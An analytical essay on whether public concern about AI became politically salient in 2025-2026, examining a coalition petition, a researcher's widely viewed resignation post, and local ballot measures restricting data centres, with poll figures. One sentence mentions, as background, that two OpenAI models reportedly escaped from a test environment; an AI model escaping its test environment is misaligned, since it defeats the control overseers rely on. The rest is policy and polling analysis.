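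Common Sense Media, which advises families on media and technology, coordinated the petition with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and other nonprofits. Supporters included Mothers Against Media Addiction, Parents Together and the Young People's Alliance. The campaign warned about AI-generated sexual material, unsafe AI "companions" and tools that collect children's data, but didn't mention extinction.

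These groups already had large audiences. Common Sense Media alone says it reaches 1.4 million educators a year, and one in 23 of them would have been enough to supply all 60,000 signatures. The campaign could therefore have succeeded by alerting people who already agreed with it to the coming Senate decision, without changing anyone's mind or priorities. The mix of groups suggests that many signers were parents and consumers with little interest in AI safety as a field. But there are no public figures on who signed, which group recruited them or whether they had contacted Congress before.

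About two weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a weaker version of the ban. The fact that the petition came first is poor evidence that it caused the result. Its 60,000 signatures average 1,200 per state, probably too few to have worried 99 senators. The margin also doesn't show how many senators had opposed the ban all along, because those who expect to lose a vote sometimes join the winners. A senator citing the petition as a reason for switching sides would be better evidence.

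The campaign also pointed to a poll in which more than four in five voters agreed that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That wording is hard to disagree with, and the question doesn't measure how much people cared. The petition fits Wiblin's view that many people already agree, but it isn't evidence that AI had become more important to them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

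On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive the same day. The post had nearly 76 million views overnight, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. Forlini (2026) put the figure at over 150 million two days later.

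Other researchers had given similar warnings to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

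- Current employees backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.
- Coxon had given up money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested.
- AI was already in the news. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the government to support tools for pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment.
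- Many people were already angry about data centres. Three organisations that track opinion found that it turned against them in February and March.
- Coxon may have been lucky. People sometimes believe a claim because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others, a process that economist Timur Kuran and legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". A post can set one off because an algorithm or a popular account happened to promote it early.

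As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right. A cascade can also make agreement look wider than it is. There have been too few resignations to show which explanation matters most. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning against data centres, so anger about them evidently wasn't enough to make his post spread widely.

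### What followed the post

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. One Republican wanted a special session on AI. House leaders showed much less urgency. The House had only four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres.

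The members of Congress Solender quotes were reacting to the warnings, and none of them mentions calls from constituents. They may have seen the post or the news coverage themselves, so their reactions don't show that the public had put pressure on anyone.

There seem to be no public counts of calls to Congress, searches or newsletter sign-ups that would measure public participation. The few available numbers are small. Two people started petitions on September 10 through Resistbot, a service that sends messages to officials. *Enact AI Regulations Now!!* names Coxon and has 1,604 signers. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, written by someone "horrified" by Anthropic's warnings, has 645.

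Even if nobody signed both, that is one signature for every 67,000 views of Coxon's post. The true rate of action must have been higher, because people could also phone, use ControlAI's form or go to a protest, and many of the views came from outside the United States or from people who saw the post twice. But the signature rate was far lower than the response to the Siliconversations video, which asked only for emails and got one for every 40 views. Forlini complained that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, what people were supposed to do.

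Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, told supporters to spend the next few days doing nothing except contacting journalists and policymakers, joining or organising protests, and speaking out. Public Citizen, one of the groups behind the 2025 petition, said voluntary pauses by companies weren't enough and criticised Congress for failing to pass safeguards. It isn't known how many people acted on either message.

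Podcasts and newsletters mostly helped spread a story that had started elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo gave his own warning on Joe Rogan's podcast soon afterwards. The newsletter The Rundown AI led its September 10 issue with the resignation (Mink, 2026, *An Anthropic exit becomes an extinction debate*) and welcomed 3,515 new readers. Without the figure for an ordinary issue, nobody can tell whether Coxon brought any of them in. Years of videos and podcasts may also have prepared people to take his post seriously, though nobody has tested this.

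The post clearly raised attention. It is harder to say whether it raised salience, because people can read about extinction and still vote on other issues, such as grocery prices. An NBC poll in October found that 3% of voters considered AI data centres the country's most important issue, but the poll didn't measure how many would have chosen losing control of AI.

### The votes on data centres

On November 3, 2026, local voters went beyond signing a petition and voted on data center restrictions. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47, including nine that never used the words "data center". The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of the 47, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

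| What people voted on | Measures | Average share for restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory questions on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A temporary halt (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| A procedure, with no mention of data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large data centres that want a tax break, and passed with 87% of the vote. The one defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected an extra review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. That measure didn't mention data centres, so it's hard to read the result as support for them.

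Lundry concludes that people say no to a data centre they can picture. In a Stockton University poll that fits this conclusion, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. But in Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four decisions that had opened land to data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. Residents may have feared that another developer would come, or wanted to overrule a council that had ignored them.

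### Who organised the votes

Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that citizens, rather than elected officials, started more than half of the measures. Ohio, with 21 measures, has the best-documented campaign. Salon's *Everyday Americans are fighting to take down data centers* (2026) describes how Conserve Ohio grew out of a village council meeting in January. Residents of Mount Orab had come to ask why houses were being torn down, and officials said they had signed non-disclosure agreements. An estate agent, two lawyers and other residents then searched property deeds, requested county records and warned people in local Facebook groups.

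Organisers in Ohio started a petition to ban large data centres throughout the state. By July 8 they had more than 105,000 of the 420,142 signatures they needed, over 1,000 volunteers, and team leaders in 70 counties. The volunteers included Trump supporters, young socialists, and Karley Baurichter, a writer and stay-at-home mother. The organisers moved their target to the 2027 election, and Matter News reports that volunteers began collecting signatures for bans in individual towns instead. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio backed ten such measures and all of them passed.

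These people seem much more like the newcomers AI outreach hopes to attract than most commenters on a federal AI rule do. They learned about the issue from council meetings, public records and neighbours. WYSU's *Ohio towns are pushing back against data centers* (2026) describes a Facebook group that shares its successes and failures so that other towns can copy what works. Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter told Mahoney that people in northern Florida brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney traces the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that had fought pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

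None of these accounts credits an AI explainer, but they describe organisers, who may differ from people who only voted. Nobody seems to have surveyed voters in these towns about where they got their information. Build American AI spent heavily in Ohio, so voters there probably heard the industry's side too.

Coxon's post can't have started this movement, because Conserve Ohio had collected its 105,000 signatures two months earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered nationwide protests against data centres in July. The post may still have won over some voters in the last eight weeks, or made others more determined to vote.

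### A local cost and a low priority

The towns weren't a random sample, since measures were most likely to appear where people had organised against a project. But the result was close to national opinion. In the CBS exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. The towns that voted may have differed from others mainly in having the question on the ballot.

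How much the issue mattered to people depends heavily on the question asked. Lundry describes a TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters that randomly split them into two halves for one question.

| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half, asked how much data centres influenced their vote | "A lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, second half, asked first whether data centres influenced it at all | Yes | 33% |
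| TrueDot, everyone | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were crucial | About 25% |

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and would presumably prefer the low numbers. But respondents were split into two halves at random, and the 24-point gap between them is good reason to be wary of NBC's 56%, which came from a question like the one the first half answered.

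Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) defends the higher estimate on the grounds that even 3% is a big change from 2024, when nobody would have named data centres, and that people who put the cost of living first may be thinking partly of their electricity bills. Both points are reasonable. In the TrueDot survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, while 15% named harm from AI and 13% water use. A local cost therefore probably did make data centres a more prominent issue, but mostly as a question about money.

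The votes also suggest that Wiblin puts too much weight on salience. In Trenton, Ohio, residents believed they needed 128 signatures to get a data center ban on the ballot, and WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026) reports that they collected more than 450. The city council rejected the petition in August in a dispute over how many signatures the law required, but the measure still reached the ballot and passed with at least 70% of the vote. A few hundred people had to care enough to sign or collect signatures, while the other voters were already voting for a governor and a senator and only had to answer one more question.

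Americans can't vote directly on superintelligence because the US has no national referendums. They have to make politicians afraid of losing their votes, and Wiblin is probably right that mild agreement isn't enough to do that. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests against future superintelligence can attract only a limited number of people, and that the movement should have built a broader coalition before sounding the alarm. Opponents of data centres are obvious candidates for that coalition, but residents of a town that bans one may be satisfied if the developer builds it in the next county.
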